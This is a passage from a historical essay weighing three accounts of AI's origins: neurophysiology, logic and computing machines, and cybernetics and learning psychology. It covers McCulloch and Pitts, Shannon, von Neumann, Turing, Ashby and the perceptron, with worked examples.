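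The second mechanism brings the image to a standard position before the brain tries to recognise it. Pitts and McCulloch suggested that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, turns the eyes until they point at the image's centre of gravity. The rest of the brain then has to recognise the shape in only one place.

Unlike the 1943 theory, the one in McCulloch's companion paper, *Modes of Functional Organization of the Cerebral Cortex*, was compared with measurements. McCulloch described the cortex as about a hundred cells deep and imagined a sheet of excitation sweeping up and down through it, one cell per synaptic delay. At half a millisecond per cell, a sweep up and back takes a tenth of a second. This matched the finding that perceptions blur when images or sounds follow one another at about ten per second. McCulloch also thought that large electrodes could detect the sweep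 in an idle cortex, and that it was lost among other signals when the cortex was busy. He called the idea a "fancy", but one that "prescribes experiment, predicts outcome, invites refutation".

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since McCulloch acknowledged in the same paper that the idle rhythm might come partly from the thalamus, deeper in the brain. The brain theorist Michael Arbib concluded in *A Note on How We Know Universals* that the averaging theory did not seem to have been confirmed. He still considered the 1947 paper McCulloch's most important contribution to brain theory. In the model of the colliculus, many neurons arranged in layers like a map share the work without needing a central part of the brain to direct them. Arbib also credited the paper with ideas that physiologists later pursued about neurons that detect particular features.

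### The frog's eye

By the 1950s the two men had exchanged roles. McCulloch, the experimenter, worked mainly with pencil and paper, while Pitts insisted on facts from the laboratory. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) reported an experiment that Lettvin carried out with the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, and McCulloch and Pitts also put their names to the paper.

A frog is a good subject because it hunts by sight but notices only certain things. It will starve among dead flies because they do not move. Earlier experimenters had mostly tested the eye with spots of light. Lettvin and Maturana instead placed the frog in front of a hemisphere and used magnets to move small objects across its inner surface. They used fine electrodes to record impulses from single fibres in the optic nerve and from the places where the fibres end in the brain.

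They found four main kinds of fibre, each of which responds to a different feature of the scene:

- Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters their part of the scene, and keep firing if it stays.
- Convexity detectors fire for a small, dark, rounded object that moves into view.
- Moving-edge detectors fire for any edge that moves.
- Dimming detectors fire when the light gets weaker.

The convexity detectors attracted the most attention, because they respond to roughly what a fly looks like to a frog. These fibres did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They fired vigorously when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The four kinds of fibre end in four separate layers of the brain, each of which forms a map of the scene.

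The result gave some support to the 1943 idea that the activity of one nerve cell can amount to a statement about the world. One can reasonably translate the firing of a convexity detector as "something small and dark is moving here". But the cells did not work as the theories had predicted. Arbib notes that the processes in the frog's brain are not those that Pitts and McCulloch proposed in 1947 for the mammalian cortex. The eye also does much of the sorting before any signal reaches the brain.

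Lettvin recalled in *Warren and Walter* that he and Maturana had great difficulty persuading colleagues that these were findings rather than speculations. Engineers took an interest first, and the work suddenly became fashionable.

### How much one neuron can do

Physiologists now credit the single neuron with far more computing ability than McCulloch and Pitts did. Much of the evidence concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons*, recorded from brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced electrical spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew stronger. In a computer model, one active input set off a large spike in such a dendrite but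 two together did not, so the dendrite could compute exclusive-or, which a single McCulloch–Pitts neuron cannot.

Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to see how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this with a detailed simulation of a cell from a rat's cortex and needed a network of five to eight layers to predict the cell's impulses to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex* and found human cells harder to imitate than rat cells, largely because human dendrites have more surface area and branch differently. Both results come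 from simulated neurons, so they depend on how accurate the simulations are.

These findings do little to undermine the theorems of 1943, because a designer can replace one complicated neuron with a net of simple units, as McCulloch and Pitts did for neurons with changing thresholds. The findings are harder to reconcile with their psychology, which held that no mental event could be smaller than the activity of a whole neuron. If a single dendrite can compute what a three-unit net computes, there is no obvious reason to treat the whole neuron as the smallest unit.

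## The view that AI came from logic and computing machines

The second account of AI's origins gives nerve cells almost no role. Logicians expressed reasoning as explicit rules, Turing described a machine that could follow any such rules, and engineers built it. On this view, people would have programmed such machines to reason even if McCulloch and Pitts had never met. The 1943 paper lends this account some support, because all three works it cites are books on logic.

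### From Boole to the universal machine

Boole made it possible to calculate with statements, but his algebra could not easily express one such as "every number is smaller than some other number". In 1879 the German logician Gottlob Frege published a notation that could, using signs for "all" and "some". He also required every step of a proof to follow from earlier steps by a stated rule. Many AI programs later stored knowledge in descendants of his notation. Russell and Whitehead wrote a large number of proofs in the same style, and the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program, took its problems from them.

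Hilbert treated proofs as strings of symbols that mathematicians could study like any other mathematical object. Turing showed that the general decision procedure Hilbert wanted is impossible, but a machine can still go through all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually find one if one exists. If there is no proof, the machine may search forever. Even if there is one, the search may take too long, because the number of candidates grows enormously with length. A practical theorem-proving program therefore has to shorten the search, and how to do this became a central problem of early AI.

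Turing's 1936 paper also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape carries a description of that machine. For example, the description of the two-state machine that writes 010101 has two lines: "in state 1, print 0, move right, go to state 2" and "in state 2, print 1, move right, go to state 1". The universal machine looks up the line for the current state, carries it out and records the new state. The same machine can do a different task if it is given different lines, so building an intelligent machine might require only the right program.

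In 1945 Turing began to design a real computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, quote a letter in which Turing told the psychiatrist Ross Ashby that the ACE was analogous to his universal machine and could model any other machine if it stored suitable instructions. They think his wartime experience of electronics linked the universal machine to the ACE. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, the Colossus machines had carried out Boolean operations electronically.

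### Shannon's switches

Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, applied Boole's algebra to relays, the electrically operated switches in telephone exchanges. He gave every circuit a "hindrance" of 0 if it was closed, so that current could pass, and 1 if it was open. X + Y stands for two switches in series and XY for two in parallel. His basic rules match ordinary arithmetic except that 1 + 1 = 1, because two open switches in series still make an open circuit.

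Shannon used these rules to derive a standard set of axioms for Boolean algebra, so every theorem about true and false statements is also a theorem about circuits. A series connection corresponds to OR because 1 means "open" and the circuit is open if X or Y is open. Modern descriptions usually treat the same connection as AND because they describe when current passes.

Suppose an engineer connects a contact of switch X in series with a parallel pair, made of a second contact of X and a contact of Y. The hindrance is X + XY. With two switches there are only four cases to check:

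| X | Y | Parallel pair, XY | Whole circuit, X + XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the same as the first, so the engineer can remove the parallel pair and keep a single contact of X. In one of Shannon's own examples, the algebra reduces a circuit from thirteen contacts to six. He also designed an electric combination lock and a binary adder. He wrote that relays could perform any operation that can be described completely in a finite number of steps with words such as "if", "or" and "and". Von Neumann later credited McCulloch and Pitts with much the same result for nerve nets.

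Others found the connection independently of Shannon. In Japan, Akira Nakashima and Masao Hanzawa developed an algebra of relay circuits in the 1930s. According to KubeDojo's *The Physical Bridge*, they first cited Boole in 1940, and Shannon cited Nakashima's work in 1949. In the Soviet Union, Victor Shestakov reached a similar theory in the 1930s but did not publish it until 1941. The logic of switching evidently did not depend on Shannon or on a theory of the brain. Bullynck's *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* (2019) finds that Shannon's method at first helped in only a few situations, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how.

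### What the 1943 paper added

Neither time delay nor loops were new to the logic of circuits in 1943. Shannon had written X(t − p) for the contacts of a relay that responds p seconds late. He also had an equation for a "lock-in" relay, which keeps itself on after someone presses a start switch R, until someone opens a stop switch S:

X = RX + S

When R has opened again (R = 1) and S is still closed (S = 0), the equation becomes X = X. This is true whether the relay is on or off, so Shannon had to add in words that the relay stays as it was.

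McCulloch and Pitts gave every unit the same delay, which removes the ambiguity. In their style the equation would be

X(t) = R(t−1)X(t−1) + S(t−1)

and in the same situation it becomes X(t) = X(t−1), so the relay keeps its previous state. For Shannon, delayed and self-locking relays were special cases to deal with as they arose. The 1943 paper made one step of delay a property of every part, and any loop then had a definite behaviour.

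McCulloch and Pitts also asked what nets of a certain kind could do at all, and compared the answer with Turing's machines. This was a more general question than Shannon's, since he wanted methods for designing circuits with few components. They reached it by studying nerves, although an engineer could have reached it through relays, and Kleene's theory of finite automata grew out of it.

### The EDVAC report

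Von Neumann applied the 1943 model in his 1945 report on the EDVAC, a computer planned at the University of Pennsylvania. He compared its arithmetic unit, control unit and memory to the associative neurons of the nervous system, and its input and output to sensory and motor neurons.

Von Neumann then described the basic "element" of any digital computer. It has at least two distinct states and sends out the same kind of signals as it receives. It draws its energy from a separate source, so one incoming signal can produce several outgoing ones of full strength. Relays and vacuum tubes can meet these conditions, and von Neumann noted that neurons do too. He took the all-or-none law, absolute inhibition and the synaptic delay from McCulloch and Pitts, left out complications such as changing thresholds, and drew the computer's circuits as nets of idealized neurons. The historian William Aspray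 explains in an introduction to the report that this allowed von Neumann to set out the machine's logic without choosing particular components.

Von Neumann planned to add binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right, as people do on paper. A net of six threshold units can do this. Three of the units each receive the current digit of each number and the output of the carry unit.

- The carry unit has a threshold of two, so it fires if at least two lines are active.
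- The "any" unit has a threshold of one.
- The "all" unit has a threshold of three.
- The "one only" unit is excited by "any" and inhibited by the carry unit, so it fires if exactly one line was active.
- A relay delays the signal from "all" by a step.
- The sum unit fires if either "one only" or the relay has fired.

The digit of the sum should be 1 when one or three lines are active, and the sum unit delivers it three steps later. To add 7 (0111 in binary) and 3 (0011), the net runs as follows:

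| Step | Digit of 7 | Digit of 3 | Carry unit | Active lines | Sum unit, three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column, read from bottom to top, is 1010, which is ten in binary. The carry unit's output runs back to its own input, and its delay of one step holds the carry until the next pair of digits arrives, so one small net can add numbers of any length. Shannon's adder followed the same rules but needed a separate set of relays for every column.

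The 1943 paper is the only publication that von Neumann cites in his EDVAC report, which supports Olshausen and Hillar's view that digital computers and neural networks share an origin. But he took a notation from it, not the plan of the computer. Aspray notes that the Pennsylvania engineers began considering storing instructions in the machine at least eight months before von Neumann joined them, and that their leaders, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, claimed the idea as their own. According to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, Harry Huskey, who drew up the first detailed hardware designs for the EDVAC, said the report was no help to him. Engineers would very probably have built stored-program computers without the McCulloch–Pitts neuron. The dispute over who had the idea also weakens the logicians' claim, since Eckert and Mauchly came to it through electronics, not through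 Hilbert's problem.

### Turing's route to machine intelligence

Turing read von Neumann's report before writing his own proposal for the ACE, which was far more concrete and included circuit designs, sample programs and a cost estimate. He preferred simple hardware and complicated programs. In a memo that Copeland and Proudfoot quote, he complained that a rival British design followed the American tradition of "solving one's difficulties by means of much equipment rather than by thought". Turing also suggested in the proposal that a computer could probably learn to play very good chess, if its users accepted occasional serious mistakes.

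In February 1947 Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the brain was a digital computing machine. He wanted a computer that could learn from experience by altering its own instructions. Some people thought that the theorems of the 1930s ruled out machine intelligence, and he replied that the theorems applied only to machines that never make mistakes. Human mathematicians make mistakes, and he asked that machines be given the same allowance.

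Turing developed these ideas in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. It treats intellectual activity as consisting mainly of various kinds of search, and suggests solving problems by having a machine look for proofs. It also describes "unorganised machines", Turing's term for networks that start with random connections and acquire a purpose through training.

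In the simplest kind, the A-type, each unit takes its inputs from two units chosen at random. It fires at every step unless both fired at the previous step. Unlike a McCulloch–Pitts unit, it fires when neither input fires, so it can produce NOT without a source that is always active. These units alone are enough to build every Boolean function.

Each connection in a B-type machine has a small circuit with a memory, which a trainer can set so that the circuit either reverses the signal or always sends 1. Turing wrongly claimed that a large enough B-type could be trained to do any job. Once the trainer has fixed the settings, the network cannot compute AND or NOT, because each unit can do only one of three things. It computes OR if both of its connections reverse their signals, repeats the source of the reversing connection if only one does, and never fires if neither does.

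Copeland and Proudfoot noticed that B-types could not compute every Boolean function and suggested putting two of the small circuits on each connection, so that the two reversals cancel out. *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*, on the website Compucology, accuses them of passing off the repaired design as Turing's in later writings. In their 1996 paper, they present it as their own remedy.

Turing had no method for deciding which connections to change. He came closer with a third design, the P-type, a modified Turing machine with an incomplete table of instructions. When it reaches a blank entry, it chooses 0 or 1 at random and enters it tentatively. A "pain" signal from the trainer erases all tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Working on paper, he trained a P-type with an added tape to act as a universal machine, but he was disappointed that the process was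 so unlike teaching a child. He hoped to simulate his networks on a computer, program a "teaching policy", and check their progress like a school inspector. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first simulation of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, the year Turing died. They adjusted the strength of connections in small amounts, an idea Turing seems not to have considered.

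In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett values the game because it replaces an argument over definitions with a clearly defined task. Turing ended the paper with proposals for building a machine that could play the game, including a "child machine" that would learn from a teacher.

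Turing suggested either making the child machine as simple as possible or giving it a built-in system of logical inference. Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, is therefore only partly right to read Turing's paper as a proposal to base AI on logic.

### Did Turing know the 1943 paper?

Turing's 1948 networks resemble McCulloch–Pitts nets in that their units have two states and all update in equal steps, but his report does not mention McCulloch or Pitts. He must at least have known that their paper existed, since von Neumann cites it in the EDVAC report. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Turing extended the neural notation he found in that report. He also discussed cybernetics with Wiener in the spring of 1947, and Wiener would almost certainly have mentioned McCulloch. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*,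 consider it highly likely that Turing was aware of the work by then, and Piccinini says outright that he knew the theory.

None of this shows that Turing had read the 1943 paper or drew on it. The mathematician Max Newman, who knew him well, wrote that Turing found it hard to accept other people's work and preferred to work things out for himself. Turing's units follow a different rule from those in the 1943 paper, which has nothing like his random wiring or training. He could have found two-state units and equal time steps in von Neumann's report.

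McCulloch visited Turing in Manchester in September 1949. No record of their conversation survives, but the logician Robin Gandy recalled that Turing afterwards called McCulloch a charlatan. This is poor evidence about what Turing had read the year before, since McCulloch's talk in London that week had also disappointed an audience that later respected his research. Copeland and Proudfoot leave open whether McCulloch's work influenced Turing, which seems right. McCulloch certainly drew on Turing's 1936 paper.

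### Whether logic set AI's questions

A critic of the logical account can argue that computers made AI possible but that its questions came from the study of people and animals. Computers also made modern weather forecasting possible, but nobody thinks that the questions of meteorology came from computers. Von Neumann's examples of what the EDVAC would do were differential equations, sorting and statistics, and he required its users to give instructions "in absolutely exhaustive detail". AI's questions were about tasks for which nobody could write such instructions, such as recognising a face or learning from a mistake. Piccinini points out that Turing compared the brain to a computer only in passing and never developed a computational theory of thinking.

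Defenders of the account can reply that at least one of AI's questions, how a machine can find a proof without trying every possibility, came from logic. Turing raised several more, about chess, learning and conversation, without needing a theory of how people think. His 1948 report is weak evidence for this reply because it did not appear in print until 1968 and so had little chance to guide the field's founders. His 1950 paper is much stronger evidence because it appeared in a leading philosophy journal and soon became famous.

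The reply works in Turing's case but undermines the claim that nerve cells were incidental. When Turing wanted a machine that could learn, he looked to children and described the infant's cortex as an unorganised machine. In the letter to Ashby, he wrote that in working on the ACE he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing.

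## The view that AI came from cybernetics and the psychology of learning

Psychologists were building machines that learn before electronic computers existed. Kaempffert reported in *Uncanny Skill*, a 1934 newspaper article, that about twenty researchers had made devices from lamps, batteries and switches that behaved much like Pavlov's dogs. According to the third account of AI's origins, this work and the cybernetics of the 1940s made machine intelligence a research subject two decades before it was called AI.

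### Hull's learning machines

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had found that a dog learns to salivate at a bell that regularly sounds just before food arrives. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, thought that a machine could learn in the same way. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) recounts that Hull had a background in logic and engineering and had already built a device that drew conclusions from syllogisms. A working model of learning would also counter the psychologist William McDougall's claim that no machine could change its behaviour on the basis of memory.

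Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced their machine in 1929. Its memory consisted of U-shaped tubes of mercury and toluene, a liquid that expands when heated. Warming a tube made the toluene push the mercury up until it touched a wire and completed a circuit. When the tube cooled, the mercury sank and the circuit broke. In Cordeschi's simplified version, a lamp stands for saliva, and there are buttons for food, a bell and a second signal such as a light. Training takes four steps:

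1. At first the food button lights the lamp and the bell button does not.
2. The experimenter holds down the bell button for a couple of seconds. Current warms the first tube, and its mercury rises and closes a circuit.
3. The experimenter presses the food button. The lamp lights, and current also flows through the first tube to a heating wire around the second.
4. The mercury in the second tube rises until it touches a wire from the bell button. The bell button now lights the lamp by itself.

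If the experimenter presses only the food button, the first tube stays cold and nothing warms the second, so the machine learns only when the bell comes first. It also forgets as the second tube cools. The neuron m in the 1943 net did a similar job, but it learned completely in one trial and never forgot.

The second tube also contained a shorter wire from the light button. Further heating raised the mercury to this wire too, and the light button then lit the lamp, though more dimly. If the experimenter had trained the machine with the bell and light together, it seemed to have learned to respond to each. But Cordeschi points out that the light button would have worked even if the experimenter had never used it in training, so the same behaviour could illustrate a different principle of Pavlov's, that a trained response spreads weakly to other signals. Hull and the engineer Robert Krueger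 soon designed a better circuit, in which storage cells charged during learning and ran down when the reward stopped.

Other builders made machines that learned by trial and error. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson hung an iron pendulum among three electromagnets. The magnet that started out weakest represented the right answer. The pendulum swung to whichever magnet was strongest, and an automatic device then weakened that magnet if it was a wrong answer and strengthened it if it was the right one. Ellson compared the machine with figures Hull had worked out for an imaginary animal. Both found the right answer on the sixth try in the first round, and on the first try by the fourth round. Cordeschi thinks this may be the first detailed comparison of an organism's intelligent performance with a machine's.

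Thomas Ross, an electrical engineer, and the psychologist Stevenson Smith completed a three-wheeled robot in the same year. On its first run through a maze of twelve forks, it entered every blind alley. At each fork it raised or lowered one of twelve tabs on a rotating disk, and on its second run it followed the tabs and made no mistakes. No rat learns a maze so perfectly, and Ross did not claim that a brain contains anything like the disk. He argued that a working machine proves only that a machine can do the task, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same result.

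Rashevsky, who later founded the Chicago school of mathematical biophysics, also joined in. In 1931 he designed a machine of nine Hull-type units that would respond to one pattern of sound and ignore others. He thought a larger one could in principle learn a language, at "extraordinary expense and work". Rashevsky was thus already drawing on the psychology of learning ten years before McCulloch came to his seminar.

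Hull did not think trial and error amounted to planning. He imagined a "psychic machine" that would contain a copy of part of the world and could act before events happened, an idea close to Craik's internal models. Neither he nor his followers built one. Hull gave up making machines in the mid-1930s, and no reason appears in the published parts of his notebooks.

### Purpose as feedback

McDougall also objected to mechanism because animals act for the sake of a future goal, and a future event cannot cause a present one. A wartime project led to an answer when Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs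 and an intended one.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, published in January 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock does not, even though it serves its owner's purpose. They singled out behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which the object's present error relative to its goal controls what it does next, so the future does not have to cause anything.

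Their example was a machine that steers towards a moving light. In a simple version with a stationary light, the machine starts out pointing 40 degrees too far to the right, and at each step it turns back by a fixed multiple k of its error. If e is the error, then

e(next) = e − ke = (1 − k)e.

| Step | Error if k = 0.5 | Error if k = 1.5 | Error if k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40° | 40° | 40° |
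| 1 | 20° | −20° | −60° |
| 2 | 10° | 10° | 90° |
| 3 | 5° | −5° | −135° |

With k = 0.5 the machine turns smoothly towards the light. With k = 1.5 it overshoots each time but still settles. With k = 2.5 each correction is so strong that it increases the error, as in the unstable inhibitory loop that Pitts had studied.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. Thinking about machines led Rosenblueth and his colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, a proposal that physiologists could test.

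Some goal-directed actions use no feedback while they happen. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. A cat chasing a mouse does use feedback, but it must also predict, because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and his colleagues ranked predictions by the number of paths that must be foreseen. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

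Their definition works less well when the goal is missing. Someone who feels around in the dark for a glass that is not there is acting with a purpose, but receives no signals from the glass. McCulloch's example of a steam engine's governor, in *Machines That Think and Want*, suggests a remedy. Two balls on a spinning shaft fly outwards as the engine speeds up, and their movement reduces the steam. The length of a connecting link sets the speed at which the engine settles. The goal is therefore a setting inside the machine, and it exists even if the engine never reaches that speed. McCulloch pointed out that changing the link takes almost no work compared with what the engine does. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, he concluded more generally that information travels round such a circuit and that the energy involved does not matter.

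The philosopher Richard Taylor, a critic of the theory, called the 1943 essay "highly original and provocative". In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, he wrote that its suggestions had gained an importance within a few years that was not fully apparent at first.

### The Macy meetings and the Ratio Club

Much of that importance came from the Macy meetings, named after the medical foundation that paid for them. At the first, in March 1946, von Neumann explained digital computers and the physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó explained nerve cells. Wiener and Rosenblueth then spoke on goal-seeking. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson attended and wanted to apply feedback to societies. In 1951 Shannon brought a maze-solving machine that stored the direction in which it had last left each square, much as Ross's robot had recorded its turns.

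Britain had a smaller and less formal group, the Ratio Club. John Bates, a London neurologist, founded it, and it met mainly between September 1949 and July 1953. In *Machine Intelligence*, Husbands lists Turing, Ashby, the physiologist Horace Barlow and the brain-wave researcher Grey Walter among its twenty-one members. Many of the biologists had worked on radar during the war and had come to think of a radar set as an artificial sense organ. Turing's membership makes it hard to separate this account of AI's origins from the one based on logic and computing.

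Walter had finished two small mobile robots by late 1949. They had analogue electronic circuits for nervous systems, reacted to each other, and returned to a hutch to recharge. Husbands considers them the first mobile robots built explicitly to study ideas about the brain.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby, a psychiatrist, built the homeostat in 1948 to show how a machine could adapt to conditions its designer had not foreseen. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each magnet's position set the current that its unit sent to the others, and the currents a unit received moved its magnet. The homeostat's only task was to keep all four magnets near the centre.

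In each unit, a rotary switch with 25 positions set the strength and direction of the incoming currents, using values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, its switch moved to the next position. This continued until the switches reached settings that kept every magnet within limits. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations.

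When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together with a rod, the homeostat usually became stable again after some searching. Besides ordinary feedback, which corrects a movement, the homeostat had a second kind that changed its connections whenever the first failed. Ashby took this to show that an animal could adapt without a designer or any knowledge of what it was doing. In 1954 the psychologist Wladyslaw Sluckin wondered what McDougall would have said about it.

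The homeostat is weaker evidence about learning. Ashby held in *Design for a Brain* that a nervous system tends to adapt better as it gains experience of the world. But the homeostat lost its old solution when its switches moved to new settings, and if the earlier conditions returned, it might have to search again. Random search also scales badly. Ten units would have about 95 trillion combinations of settings, and the machine could not detect when a failed combination was nearly right.

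### A rule for changing connections

Cordeschi notes that in 1960 the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer distinguished feedback, which corrects an action in progress, from learning, which improves the action next time. To learn, a network needs a rule that determines which connections to change after each experience, and in which direction. The 1943 paper had no such rule, and McCulloch later admitted in *Machines That Think and Want* that physiologists did not know what changes in the nerves underlie learning.

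Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, proposed a rule in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). If one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, he suggested, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. In modern notation, the change in the strength w of a connection is

Δw = ηxy,

where x and y are 1 if the first and second cells fire and 0 if they do not, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, ten joint firings add 1 to the strength. Hebb thought that groups of cells that were often active together would become linked in this way, and that such groups were the basis of ideas. He took inspiration from Pavlov and Hull, though he criticized both.

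Hebb's rule does not depend on whether the result was good. If a connection makes an animal turn into a blind alley, the rule strengthens it each time the animal makes the mistake. McCulloch wrote that mere change with use could not explain why animals repeat what brings them to their goals, and suggested that the connections to strengthen were those in use just before the animal reached its goal.

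Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student, built a machine on this principle with Dean Edmonds in 1951. According to Akst's *Machine, Learning, 1951*, it had forty artificial neurons joined through a plugboard, and simulated rats, shown as lights, learned to find their way through a maze. Minsky explained in an interview for Web of Stories that each neuron had a volume control, which set the probability that an incoming signal would get through. When a signal got through, a capacitor stored a charge for a few seconds. When the operator gave a reward, the machine turned up the controls of the neurons whose capacitors were still charged.

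If twenty of the forty neurons passed a signal before a reward, the machine strengthened all twenty, even if only five had helped. The method relies on repetition, because the useful neurons will be active before most rewards and the others before only some.

### Farley and Clark's simulation

Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated this kind of learning on a digital computer in 1954. Each simulated element's threshold jumped after it fired and then gradually fell back, and its excitation faded with time. The program connected the elements at random, with a 75 per cent chance of a connection from any element to any other. Each connection had a whole-number weight from 0 to 15.

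In the nets Farley and Clark used for later tests, eight elements received the input and eight produced the output. The input was either 11110000 or 00001111, where 1 marks an element that the program stimulated. They divided the output elements into two groups and wanted one pattern to cause more firing in the first group and the other pattern more in the second. At each step the program checked whether the output had just moved in the right direction. If it had, the program added one to the weight of every connection that had just helped to fire an element; otherwise it subtracted one from those weights.

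The program never checked which connections in the net had contributed to the result, so it often changed some of them the wrong way. Most nets still learned, usually in about five minutes, though a few never did. The nets generally learned even when the program flipped each input digit with a probability of one in four.

Farley and Clark then stopped all changes to the trained nets and showed them all 256 possible inputs. They expected a net to group each input with the training pattern it resembled more. In 74 of the inputs, one half has at least two more active elements than the other. By their figures, one net put 44 of these in the expected class and two in the opposite one, and gave no clear answer for 28. When three nets voted, they put none of the 74 in the wrong class but left many undecided. A randomly wired net had learned from two examples and applied that learning to inputs it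 had never received.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron used a more precise rule. In its usual form, sensors send signals through fixed, random connections to a layer of intermediate units, which connect to a response unit through adjustable weights. *Memorization and Memory Devices in Early Machine Learning* (Dobson, 2023) traces the word "weights" to weighted connections between mechanical devices. In an early demonstration, described in Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, Rosenblatt trained the perceptron to tell whether a black dot was on the left or the right of a card. It could then classify dots in new positions.

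The response unit is a threshold unit with weights. Let y be 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not, and let t be the correct answer. In the simplest version of the rule, each example changes the weight of every input x, and the threshold θ, as follows:

new w = old w + (t − y)x

new θ = old θ − (t − y)

If the answer is right, t − y is 0 and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired but did not, the weights of the active inputs go up by one and the threshold goes down by one. If the unit fired when it should not have, those weights go down by one and the threshold goes up by one.

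Suppose a trainer teaches the unit the burglar alarm's rule, door AND NOT switch. Both weights start at 0 and the threshold at 1. The trainer goes through the four cases in the same order each time: door only, both, switch only, neither. The table lists the unit's six mistakes.

| Round | Active inputs | Sum of weights | Threshold | Mistake | New door weight | New switch weight | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
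| 1 | Door | 0 | 1 | Silent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Door and switch | 1 | 0 | Fired | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Door | 0 | 1 | Silent | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Door and switch | 0 | 0 | Fired | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | Door | 0 | 1 | Silent | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | Neither | 0 | 0 | Fired | 1 | −2 | 1 |

In the fourth round the unit gets all four cases right. The open door gives a sum of 1, which reaches the threshold, and the other three cases give −1, −2 and 0. McCulloch and Pitts would have had to wire the inhibitory connection by hand, but the perceptron learned it by correcting its errors. As in the steering machine, t − y is an error, and the rule uses it as negative feedback to adjust the connections instead of a movement.

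Rosenblatt and others proved that if some combination of weights and threshold gives the right answer for every example, the perceptron learning rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. If no such combination exists, as with exclusive-or on two direct inputs, the rule never stops making corrections. It also does not change the earlier connections, so it cannot improve the intermediate units. Critics later emphasized these limits.

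Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Like McCulloch and Pitts, he was trying to explain the mind, though he expected inventors of AI systems to use his principles.

### Analogies, gadgets and methods

One objection to this view is that cybernetics never produced a method for reasoning. Ross's robot could run one kind of maze and the homeostat could keep four magnets steady, but neither could prove a theorem or plan a journey. McCulloch compared learning to magnetizing an iron bar, but he admitted that nobody had the mathematics for either. Rosenblueth and his colleagues expected any robot that an engineer could then build to have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. Feedback, the movement's most successful idea, became mainly a tool for engineers. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener feared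 that feedback had become so familiar that readers would find him trite.

The objection holds for reasoning. Pickering contrasts symbolic AI, which models the brain as a thinker, with cybernetics, which models it as acting on the world through feedback loops. Husbands recounts that symbol-manipulating programs came to dominate after 1956, and that for a time "artificial intelligence" meant only work of that kind.

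The argument is much less convincing about learning. The perceptron rule is a definite procedure that anyone can apply to any set of labelled examples, and there is a proof of when it will succeed. Farley and Clark measured how well their nets dealt with unfamiliar inputs, which is still how researchers judge a learning system. Husbands adds that biologically inspired methods became central to the field again from the late 1980s. If learning is part of intelligence, research on machine intelligence had both experiments and methods before symbolic AI became dominant.

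### Wiener and the 1943 paper

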